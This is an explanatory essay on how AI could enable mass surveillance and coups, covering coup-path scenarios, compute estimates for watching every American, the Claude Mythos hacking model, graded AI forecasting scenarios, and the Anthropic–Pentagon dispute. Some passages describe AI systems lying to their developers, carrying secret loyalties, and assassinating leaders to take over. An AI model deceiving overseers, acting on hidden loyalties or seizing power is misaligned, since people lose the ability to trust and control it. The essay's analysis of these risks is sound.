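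If coups depend on what soldiers expect of each other, an open refusal can seriously weaken a coup by showing that the outcome is still in doubt. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. According to Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

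Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If 100 copies of one AI model do the same work, each also with a 5 percent chance of refusing, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that any of them refuses stays close to 5 percent. The actual chance for humans would be lower than 99.4 percent, because officials take cues from each other and a leader can replace those who refuse, but it could be much lower and still be far above 5 percent.

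Officials' consciences have been a weaker check on surveillance than on violence. Davidson told AXRP that human officials "don't, at this point, really want to support really awful surveillance", but the Stasi found up to 280,000 people to help it watch their neighbours. The security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowd in October 1989. If that pattern is typical, a ruler gains more from replacing soldiers with machines than from replacing the people who read letters, although machines are closer to being able to read letters.

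### Before, during and after

Before a coup, surveillance strengthens a leader who already holds office. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments seldom use their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit. For example, a tax office that can audit only a few people each year could audit every donor to the opposition. Each audit could be legal, so officials and courts would have little reason to object to any single one.

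In the report's executive coup scenario, a head of state takes control of all frontier AI development. His party wins landslide elections with precisely targeted messages. He uses AI systems to watch the population, mainly to select opponents to take to court. He also uses them to carry out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers, and eventually he dissolves the legislature. The elections and the cyberattack contribute at least as much to his takeover as the surveillance does.

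During the coup itself, plotters need to find the few people who could still make it fail, such as a general about to deny on the radio that the army has changed sides, or an engineer who has noticed strange instructions in a model's training data and is looking for a reporter. AI that reads their messages could find them before they act. Surveillance is most useful while the plot still depends on people the plotters do not trust, so it matters less to an executive whose company has no human engineers left who could become whistleblowers.

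Surveillance would also help coup plotters find their targets. In the report's story of a secret build-up, a chief executive orders his robots to manufacture tiny drones, which "neutralise" key military and government officials. The drones must locate and recognise those officials, which requires good information about perhaps a few hundred people and none about the rest of the country.

After the coup, surveillance can help the new ruler stay in power by finding organisers before they gather a crowd. Davidson expects the ruler to avoid unnecessary force, since it helps if people still see him as legitimate. Robots would send protesters home, and the ruler would jail some of those who refused to cooperate. Organisers whom surveillance missed would also be less of a threat to him. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied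 with it. A ruler with enough AI workers could replace strikers and hostile civil servants, and eventually his own allies. His security would depend mainly on loyal machines, as in the argument for permanent rule in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden also co-wrote.

### A watcher for every American

The report's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people such a ruler could watch. It supposes that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, with 40 percent of that capacity in use, this comes to 8 × 10²² operations per second, which the report rounds up to 10²³.

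Davidson and colleagues estimate the number of human-equivalent AI workers by dividing this by the computation that a human brain performs. Published estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which gives a range of 1 million to 10 billion copies. They think the upper end of that range is more plausible, and a diagram in their report shows 1 to 10 billion. The table gives the share of these copies needed to assign one permanent watcher to each of about 340 million US residents.

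| Operations per second per copy | Copies available | Share needed for 340 million watchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 3.4% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 34% |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 340% |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 34,000% |

Unrounded, the first two shares are 4.3 and 43 percent. The copies work around the clock, so they need no shifts. In the first two rows, one company could watch every American continuously and still have most of its AI workers free for other work. In the last row, each resident would get about 30 minutes of attention a week, roughly what the Stasi's staff and 109,000 informers could have given each East German by the generous calculation above.

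The result depends almost entirely on how much computation it takes to do a human's work, which nobody knows to within a factor of 10,000. The top rows also require AI that can do the watcher's job as efficiently as a brain. The chips must exist, and their owner must be willing to use them for surveillance instead of earning money or designing weapons. The calculation covers only interpretation, so it leaves out the work of putting cameras and microphones near 340 million people.

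Evidence from 2026 supports some of these conditions more than others. If an H100 with its cooling and networking draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 100 million of them would need 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US electricity consumption. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but no company had anything close to this capacity in 2026. By then, AI had become very good at writing code and finding security flaws. The published surveillance tests used one-minute clips, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could follow a person's plans for months.

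A coup leader would hardly need this much monitoring. At the prices assumed earlier for ordinary AI models, interpreting continuous video of every American would cost about US$71 billion a year, and reading everything they say and write would cost about US$510 million. The leader could also assign full-time watchers only to 5 million soldiers, officials, judges, journalists and organisers, which would take 0.5 percent of 1 billion copies. Selective surveillance of this kind is more realistic during a coup than a watcher for every person.

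### What Claude Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that the company withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

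The following month, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, discussed what this implied for the risk of a coup. It is better known by its title on the forum LessWrong, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* The post argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause targeted political disruption, but it gives no probability of a coup, before or after Mythos.

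The post describes a six-step path. A small group gets early access to AI with advanced hacking abilities, looks for weaknesses in politically important infrastructure, and times an attack for a disputed election or another crisis. Public trust and coordination between institutions break down. The group then uses its existing contacts in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority, while defenders with weaker tools struggle to respond.

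Surveillance plays no part in this path, and Mythos makes only the first three steps more plausible, as the post acknowledges. In the fifth step, the plotters still need human allies to obey them, and those allies can refuse. A commenter who claims experience as a hacker adds that motivated amateurs can already break into important systems, and that breaking in seldom decides the outcome. Mythos is therefore decent evidence that AI will give small groups powerful cyberweapons, but weak evidence that those groups could govern a country afterwards. Another commenter expects the first attempts in countries with weak governments, poor civilian control of the army and a few critical computer systems, where plotters would need less help.

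Mythos is also a small test of the objection that competing developers would prevent exclusive access. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. This gap is reassuring if it is too short to plan and carry out a coup, as it surely was in 2026. But public models usually have restrictions that internal versions lack, so a public release does not show that everyone has the same capabilities.

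A nine-week lead might also matter much more later. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that progress were spread evenly, a nine-week lead would equal about a year and a half of progress at recent rates. The report also lists reasons why leads might shrink, including the theft of models and how easily the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power.

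Competition among suppliers does little to prevent singular loyalty, because a president who wants robots that obey him can buy them from several companies, as long as each agrees to his terms. It helps more against secret loyalties, because one company's systems can inspect another's, and a hidden instruction in one supplier's robots would not control the whole army.

### Robots, soldiers and orders

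A defence ministry has good reason to check whether its robots would overthrow the government. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious, but think they will abandon that caution if a rival is automating quickly. The researchers also note that today's military AI follows instructions, while human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. A robot that obeyed every order would fit this practice. Generals might not trust a robot that departed from it by refusing orders it judged illegal.

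The law may not settle the question either. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army, but that its framers did not have robots in mind. He is not confident that its text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the government could withdraw it at any time.

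One safeguard against a coup is to make military robots do nothing when they cannot tell which side in a constitutional crisis is legitimate, but this could help the plotters. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10 percent of the robots if those were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing.

The objection that somebody has to hold the buildings and make the arrests is harder to answer. The small forces in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana overthrew weak governments, and the report says that coups are rare in mature democracies. In four of its six paths, robots or drones do this work, and in the other two, human soldiers and police do it. The report cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost US$18 an hour to run and might cost less than US$1 after mass production, but a low price does not help plotters if the robots cannot do a soldier's work. As long as they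 cannot, a government that automates its surveillance still has to send human officers to the addresses it finds.

In the near term, automated surveillance would be more useful to a leader gradually weakening his opponents than to anyone trying to seize power suddenly. Gradual weakening needs fewer people willing to use violence and may need less advanced AI. Davidson expects AI to become good at coding and mathematics before it becomes good at the strategic planning that would help plotters outmanoeuvre a whole political system, because developers cannot easily check a political plan and train a model on the result.

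### Machines that refuse

AI models already decline many requests. One reader of the LessWrong post complained that Claude Opus 4.7 had cut off a conversation about it. If models reliably refused to help with coups, automation would make a country safer, because every copy would refuse, even those working for people who would have given in. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson similarly proposed giving power only to AI systems that obey the law and report suspicious activity to several people, with a separate program that detects and shuts down harmful requests.

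However, whoever controls the model can remove its refusals. AI companies keep "helpful-only" versions for internal research, which comply even with unsafe requests. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, the report's announcement on the Alignment Forum, suggested that companies could avoid making such versions, or make them only for particular tests and then delete them. This would remove one way to obtain a model without refusals, but an executive with full control of training could still order a new helpful-only version.

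Plotters might also deceive a model that would otherwise refuse to help them. A commander could give it false news or search for a legal argument that it accepts. AI systems often know less about their situation than a human official would. A colonel ordered to surround parliament can look outside or call a friend to check what is happening, but a model may have only the information that the person giving the order chooses to show it.

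### Watching the government's machines

Forethought proposes rules that would restore some of the lost human checks. Lawmakers could limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command, require several people to authorise their use, and confine the weapons to certain areas. They could require government AI to follow the law as well as instructions. They could also close the data-broker loophole, which lets agencies buy personal information from companies. Closing it would make the second step of Ball's scenario harder.

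The article also recommends logging all government use of AI and keeping the logs as federal records. Other AI systems would search the logs and report anything suspicious to a court or a congressional committee. This is close to total surveillance of the government's own AI systems. It should be much easier than watching people, since AI systems create records automatically and often write out their reasoning. AI systems also have no homes or private lives that monitoring could intrude on.

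But secrecy could defeat the plan. Military and intelligence work is often classified, and contracts frequently forbid the AI company to keep any data, so the company cannot see how officials use its models. The plan also requires someone outside the executive who can act on a warning. If the president's party controls the legislature and his appointees control the courts, an accurate report may change nothing.

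Forethought concedes that such rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that the privacy tools it recommends for citizens could also shield plotters. It sees an opportunity in the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, and in the attention that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon drew to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They want the rules in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while powerful people still do not know which of them would benefit from one.

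## AI 2027 and other year-by-year scenarios

Most of the accounts covered so far give no dates. Schneier wrote only that mass spying was about to begin, and Ball names no year for the protest in his scenario. Some AI forecasters instead write the future as a history, with a heading for every year or even every month. The parts of these scenarios that can already be checked against events contain very little about surveillance of the public.

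### Three histories of the future

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo described 2022 as realistically as he could, then assumed that all of it had happened and described 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He was at the Center on Long-Term Risk at the time, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

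Kokotajlo used the same method again with Alexander and three others in *AI 2027* (2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. China steals one of these models in February 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence at early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy at about 2029. The story splits after OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them. The company races on in one ending and slows down in the other.

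*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios with two endings each. In the slowest scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, while in the fastest, AI systems may end up ruling the planet.

A missed date counts more against some of these scenarios than others, because not all of them are meant as predictions. The stated goal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy", although its writers consider it only one of many possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations calls its own scenarios "not predictive" and selected them partly for their use to policymakers. It left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody does large-scale harm with them, because it thought them less relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. An event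 that happens in three of its ten endings therefore does not necessarily have a 30 percent chance of happening.

### Watching the staff

Kokotajlo's 2021 story comes closest to mass monitoring in its account of censorship. By 2024, neural networks at Western technology companies scan posts and memes for hate speech and a growing list of other things. Someone then thinks of training the news feed to minimise the chance that a user will write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. This covers all four stages of surveillance on a small scale: the platform records what people write, links it to an account, predicts what they will write next and changes what they see. Nobody in the story follows people with cameras or tracks their phones, however. By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir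 Putin.

In the later story, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no monitoring of the public up to early May 2027. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and no agency tries to identify them. The government worries about spies inside OpenBrain, so it adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. OpenBrain also spends about US$4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers, on paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, and its models learn from the recordings. These people consent, but the data could also help surveillance models learn to follow what one person does over long periods. The race and slowdown endings come later still, so nothing in them was due by late 2026.

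Özcan and colleagues mention monitoring more often, but usually in a sentence or two. AI companies pay office workers to record their screens and keystrokes, and give customers discounts for their data. In the Arms Race scenario, China steals American models in 2027, and the US government responds by investigating the finances and personal ties of everyone who works at a leading AI firm.

The most elaborate monitoring in these scenarios is of machines. In the ending called Multipolar World, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI, and inspectors use satellite images and tamper-evident cameras to monitor data centres and chip factories. In another ending, Silicon Blackmail, three American companies become powerful enough to make governments drop laws the companies dislike by threatening to withdraw services that everybody depends on. They do this without spying on anyone's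 opponents. Elections continue, and civil liberties remain largely intact.

The Take-off scenario contains a mild version of the shock that Bostrom thought could lead to a panopticon. In late 2028 or 2029, terrorists use a freely available model without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus. Intelligence agencies with superintelligent AI notice suspicious signals, but the terrorists still release the virus at an airport. Governments cancel flights and impose a lockdown, and only a few travellers die. Governments then crack down on laboratories, test waste water, speed up vaccine development and require disinfection systems in public buildings. These measures target the virus or the places where somebody could make one, and none requires watching the whole population. A few deaths are a much smaller shock than the ruined cities Bostrom imagined, so he could still be right.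 But frightened governments would have other defences to spend money on, and some would be quicker to build than a panopticon.

Near-total surveillance appears in one of the ten endings, Loss of Control. In early 2032, drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders within a day. China's party leadership falls, and a more liberal president "immediately repurposes the surveillance state", though its new purpose is unclear. This resembles the turnkey totalitarianism that Bostrom warned about. AI systems turn out to have carried out the killings, and they go on to build a successor called Descendent. Once Descendent takes over, "surveillance is absolute", and it stops any threat before people can act.

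That sentence presupposes all four stages, which is reasonable given that the AI systems go on to colonise hundreds of star systems. They establish total surveillance after winning power through drones, extortion and control of the infrastructure, whereas the plotters in the coup scenarios use surveillance to win power.

### Thirteen claims and three grades

The table lists the main passages that involve monitoring people or what they write. A claim is "too vague" if it gives nothing to count or if outsiders could not check it.

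| Text | Written | Claim | Projected for | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Platforms' neural networks scan posts and memes for hate speech | 2024 | Happened, but platforms already did this in 2021 |
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | News feeds steer users away from writing posts that platforms would censor | 2024 | Too vague: only the platforms could confirm it |
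| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Four censorship and propaganda regimes divide the internet | 2026 | Did not happen to the extent described |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | The Pentagon hires the leading AI company for cyber work, data analysis and research | Late 2026 | Happened early, in 2025, with several companies; whose data is unspecified |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | An AI company pays people to record themselves working, to train its models | January 2027 | Not yet due |
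| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Military and intelligence staff join an AI company's security team to prevent theft | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | AI companies pay office workers to record screens and keystrokes, to train agents | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Too vague: no number of workers or firms |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | US and Chinese intelligence agencies get early access to the best models, partly to gather intelligence | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Too vague: no targets, and mostly secret |
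| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | The NSA starts vetting people who work on AI | Early 2026 to early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | The US investigates all employees of leading AI firms after a theft | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | Intelligence agencies' AI detects signs of a bioterrorist plot | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Not yet due |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | A new Chinese president repurposes the surveillance state | Early 2032 | Not yet due |
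| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | An AI keeps humanity under absolute surveillance | From 2032 | Not yet due |

Seven of the thirteen claims are not yet due, and three are too vague to grade. Of the other three, two came true and one did not. The first success was nearly certain in advance, and the Pentagon contracts need not involve any data about the public. The three grades are therefore almost no evidence of whether near-total surveillance is on schedule.

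The shortage of claims about surveillance is also not a forecast that surveillance will stay limited. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States leads China by less than a year. The answers can combine in 512 ways, and the Centre discarded the combinations it found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant. None of the nine questions concerns surveillance, so two futures that differ only in whether police read everyone's messages would count as the same combination.

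### The propaganda that mostly didn't come

By 2026, readers could compare all five years of Kokotajlo's first story with what had happened. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had written that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before answering, often as teams of several models. He had expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

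The predictions about propaganda and censorship were much less accurate. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" because AI propaganda had appeared on a smaller scale than he feared. Left and right had not retreated to separate internets with their own software. Elon Musk bought Twitter and changed its politics, but many left-wing users stayed.

Kokotajlo used to explain the missed forecast by saying that governments, companies and parties had been slow to adopt the technology, but he is no longer sure this is true. He also gives a political explanation. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to moderate their platforms accordingly, and he assumed they would soon use AI to do it better. Then this kind of moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched to supporting Donald Trump. Training a model to change people's opinions was also technically difficult,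 because a company has to measure whether the model has changed them, and opinions may take months to change.

Surveillance forecasts share the first two weaknesses. They depend on institutions' choices, which can change with an election or a new owner. Kokotajlo was good at predicting what developers would build next but poor at predicting what powerful organisations would do with it. One text by one forecaster is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to give dated forecasts of surveillance wider margins of error than those of AI progress, even when the same people make both.

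He also told Collier that AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Secret surveillance would raise the same problem, but a system that covers almost everyone would be hard to hide completely because people would have to install the sensors, pay the suppliers and make the arrests.

Collier raised another possible bias, that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long it takes to build physical things. Kokotajlo had expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He rejected the general criticism, pointing out that he had correctly expected self-driving cars to take a long time. The disagreement matters more for surveillance that needs new hardware. A government can start reading stored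 messages as soon as it has the software, but microphones for every home would take years to make and install.

### Faster models, same police

*AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions, which are easier to grade than claims about propaganda. For example, it predicts that by mid-2025 AI agents will score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. When the forecasters graded their 2025 predictions, they found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the projected pace, an estimate they later revised to closer to 75 percent.

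In the story, AI that codes better than any human arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the projected pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. At 75 percent, it would arrive in autumn 2027. This calculation is crude because it assumes a constant pace, while in the story AI speeds up its own development. But it suggests that the forecast was too early by months rather than decades, at least so far.

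The same correction, to two thirds or three quarters of the expected speed, cannot be applied to surveillance because nobody projected a pace for it. AI ability mainly affects the interpretation stage, and how much of that ability a government uses depends on procurement, data sharing and law.

OpenBrain may have enough computing power for mass surveillance, but it does not use it that way. In March 2027 of the story, it runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed, on about 6 percent of its computing power. If each copy could do a watcher's job, they would do the work of 6 million people, or one for every 57 US residents, about the same ratio as the Stasi's when its informers are included. Because the copies can run around the clock, each resident would get about three hours of attention a week. OpenBrain has these copies write code instead, to stay ahead of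 its competitors.

Governments that do want to use AI may still be slow to get it working. In AI 2027, the Pentagon starts hiring OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the integration of its models. A police force would face similar delays and others too. The health ministry might refuse to hand over its records, or a court might demand a separate warrant for each search. While these obstacles remained, a model twice as good at reading messages would not lead the police to watch twice as many people.

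A forecaster who looks only at AI test scores can also underestimate how fast surveillance will expand. If a parliament let the police search tax, health and telephone records together, surveillance could expand sharply in a year when AI did not improve.

### Five steps at 80 percent

Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that each layer of speculation makes it less probable. Suppose a scenario reaches near-total surveillance in five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened:

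1. AI becomes able to follow what a person does over months.
2. A government buys enough of it to cover the whole population.
3. Its agencies pool their data.
4. The law permits the system, or nobody enforces the law against it.
5. The police act on the results.

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). A reader could find every step likely and still correctly put the odds at two to one against the scenario. If AI progress made the first step certain, the chance of the whole scenario would rise only to 41 percent, because the other four steps depend on governments and would still be uncertain.

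However, the steps may share a common cause, in which case multiplying 80 percent by itself gives too low a result. A government determined enough to buy such a system would probably also pool its data, change the law and use the results. If each of these last three steps had a 95 percent chance once the government had bought the system, the chance of all the steps happening would be 55 percent. People who multiply long lists of guesses often forget this and get probabilities that are far too small.

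A detailed scenario can be unlikely even when its outcome is likely, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. Near-total surveillance might come through a police programme, a company's products or a wartime emergency. If these routes were independent and each had a 33 percent chance of producing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 70 percent.

Adding dates to a scenario gives it more ways to be wrong. Kokotajlo's first story places the fight between the United States and China over chip exports in 2024, but it began in 2022. The story also has AI matching expert humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. A program called Cicero came close in 2022, though its opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. Anyone who grades such a story has to decide whether predicting the right event in the wrong year counts as a success.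 For a warning about surveillance it mostly should, because losing privacy still matters if it happens a few years later than predicted.

### What the detail is good for

Detail may make a story less likely to be true, but Kokotajlo includes it because writing out each step reveals problems that abstract discussion hides. Sometimes a future that sounded absurd turns out to consist of ordinary steps, and sometimes the writer finds a gap in the plot and cannot fix it. Writing the story can also raise questions that nobody has asked. In 2021, for example, he had to work out what chatbots would say when millions of people asked them about their feelings.

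Detail also makes it easier to find out where a forecast went wrong. Kokotajlo expected the assistants of 2026 to play video games with their users. They mostly don't. He told Collier that following a game in real time means processing a huge number of visual tokens, and that the extra revenue would be small. He thinks he should have done more "napkin math" on the business case. The same problem affects surveillance, since interpreting video of a person costs far more than reading what the person says and writes. A scenario writer who considered this would probably have the police reading everyone's messages years before they watched everyone on camera.

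Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that most stories are written backwards, from an ending the author has chosen. He and his co-authors wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* forwards, without aiming at any particular result. For the slowdown ending, they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation, which the AI Futures Project admits was harder. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence that a good outcome is conceivable than that it is likely. The same caution applies to stories written to end in a surveillance state.

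None of the three texts applies the method to surveillance. A history that did would specify which agency signs a contract and by when, which databases it can search a year later, which court could stop it, and how many innocent people the system flags. Ball's scenario has much of this causal order but no deadlines. Deadlines would let readers notice after the second or third step that events had diverged from the scenario, long before they could check its ending.

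## Amodei's warning and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The year-by-year scenarios contain only a few sentences on surveillance of the public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave it much more attention in an essay published on 26 January 2026. About five weeks later, the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

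### Four tools for an autocrat

Amodei's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be one to two years away, or considerably further, and sees a very strong chance that it comes within the next few years. These dates are for the AI rather than for a surveillance state. He expects many of the social consequences to take a few years longer, and says he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

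Surveillance is one of four uses of powerful AI that Amodei thinks favour autocracies. He says a strong enough model could probably break into any computer system, then read and interpret everyone's electronic communications. It could do the same for face-to-face conversations if a government built enough recording devices or took over existing ones. The government could then list everyone who disagrees with it on any issue, including people who had never said so, find pockets of disloyalty, and "stamp them out before they grow". He calls this a true panopticon, on a scale that does not exist even in China.

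The other three tools would do things that surveillance cannot. Millions or billions of autonomous armed drones could defeat foreign armies and also follow every citizen. An AI companion that had known someone for years could persuade them to be loyal, leaving fewer dissidents to find. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how best to use the other tools. Like Davidson and colleagues, he fears that machines would carry out orders that people might refuse. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over another country without fighting, in which case its allies would never see a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

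He ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression:

1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI come next. The tools need so few operators that a government could get round the laws and norms that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people.
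3. Other undemocratic countries with large datacentres could seize them, but most cannot develop frontier models.
4. AI companies have the models, the expertise and the users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategists have legitimate uses and would allow them with safeguards, mainly to prevent a handful of people from commanding a drone army alone. He also wants the United States to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China. He supports new civil-liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and an international taboo under which some large-scale AI surveillance might count as a crime against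 humanity.

### What the list of dissidents requires

The surveillance passage rests on three assumptions: an AI can get into nearly every computer system, its owner has enough computing power to read billions of conversations, and a state is willing to use both.

The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found make the first assumption look less far-fetched than it did in January. But the scenario Amodei fears depends on one country having much better AI than everyone defending against it. Copying a foreign country's communications also requires moving enormous amounts of data unnoticed. A government watching its own residents has an easier job, because it can order telephone companies to hand over the data and may not need to break into anything.

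At the price assumed earlier (US$0.10 per million tokens), a model could read a billion conversations of 1,000 tokens each for US$100,000. Reading everything that 8.2 billion people say and write would cost about US$12 billion a year. The United States alone spends several times that a year on intelligence.

It is harder to say whether the model could recognise disloyalty. Suppose 30 million of a country's 100 million adults oppose a war. A model that recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else would list 27 million real opponents and 7 million other people. That is accurate enough for a government that wants to give jobs only to the loyal. If the government is looking for 10,000 people ready to organise against it, the same error rates would produce 9,000 correct names and about 10 million wrong ones. Amodei's list of people who disagree is therefore more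 plausible than his early detection of disloyal groups, which would need a far more accurate model.

### Chips, contracts and motives

Export controls help Anthropic's business because Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as a "positioning statement" by one of the leaders of the commercial race he describes. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats this race as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

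Anthropic was also selling to the agencies that might misuse its models. In November 2024 it partnered with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. It signed a US$200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Palantir's software combines scattered records into searchable profiles, and its customers include the immigration authorities. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic helped to sell the kind of analysis its chief executive warns about. Amodei answers that democracies need such tools against autocracies but must not use them on their own citizens. How well that answer holds depends on the limits that prevent such use.

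A financial motive is a reason to check Amodei's argument, but it does not refute it. He argues that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive during those years. If powerful AI takes fifteen years, withholding chips achieves much less, because he expects China to be making its own by then. He says he would oppose selling chips to China even in that case.

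### Mowshowitz's reply

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but disputes much of the rest. He gives powerful AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and thinks Amodei lacks imagination about what it would do. If an AI could break into any computer and make sense of all the world's information, he writes, surveillance should be rather far down the list of worries. He argues that a country of geniuses would quickly improve itself and solve robotics, so a ruler would not spend years using it as a better secret police.

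This objection is strong if all the abilities in Amodei's definition arrive together, but they need not. Models could already summarise and sort conversations in 2023, long before anyone had a model that could break into everything. The objection does not defeat a weaker version of the warning, in which a government uses AI to read what it can already lawfully access. This version is also easier to believe than Amodei's.

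Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that Amodei, who heads an AI company, ranks AI companies last. In Mowshowitz's view, power would go to whoever had access to the most cooperative AI systems and to capital. He says the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He thinks the greater danger to democracy is that governments will stop needing people as workers, soldiers or officials. Surveillance would then matter less, as in *AGI and Lock-in*.

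He accepts that democracies must draw lines somewhere, and says that holding to them has to hurt if it is going to work. Anthropic soon experienced that hurt in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Two exceptions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the essay. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of the dispute from a later court petition. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

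In January 2026 the Pentagon again asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its AI. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant unrestricted access. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes operational decisions, but said Anthropic's two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, concerned broad areas of use. He also thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

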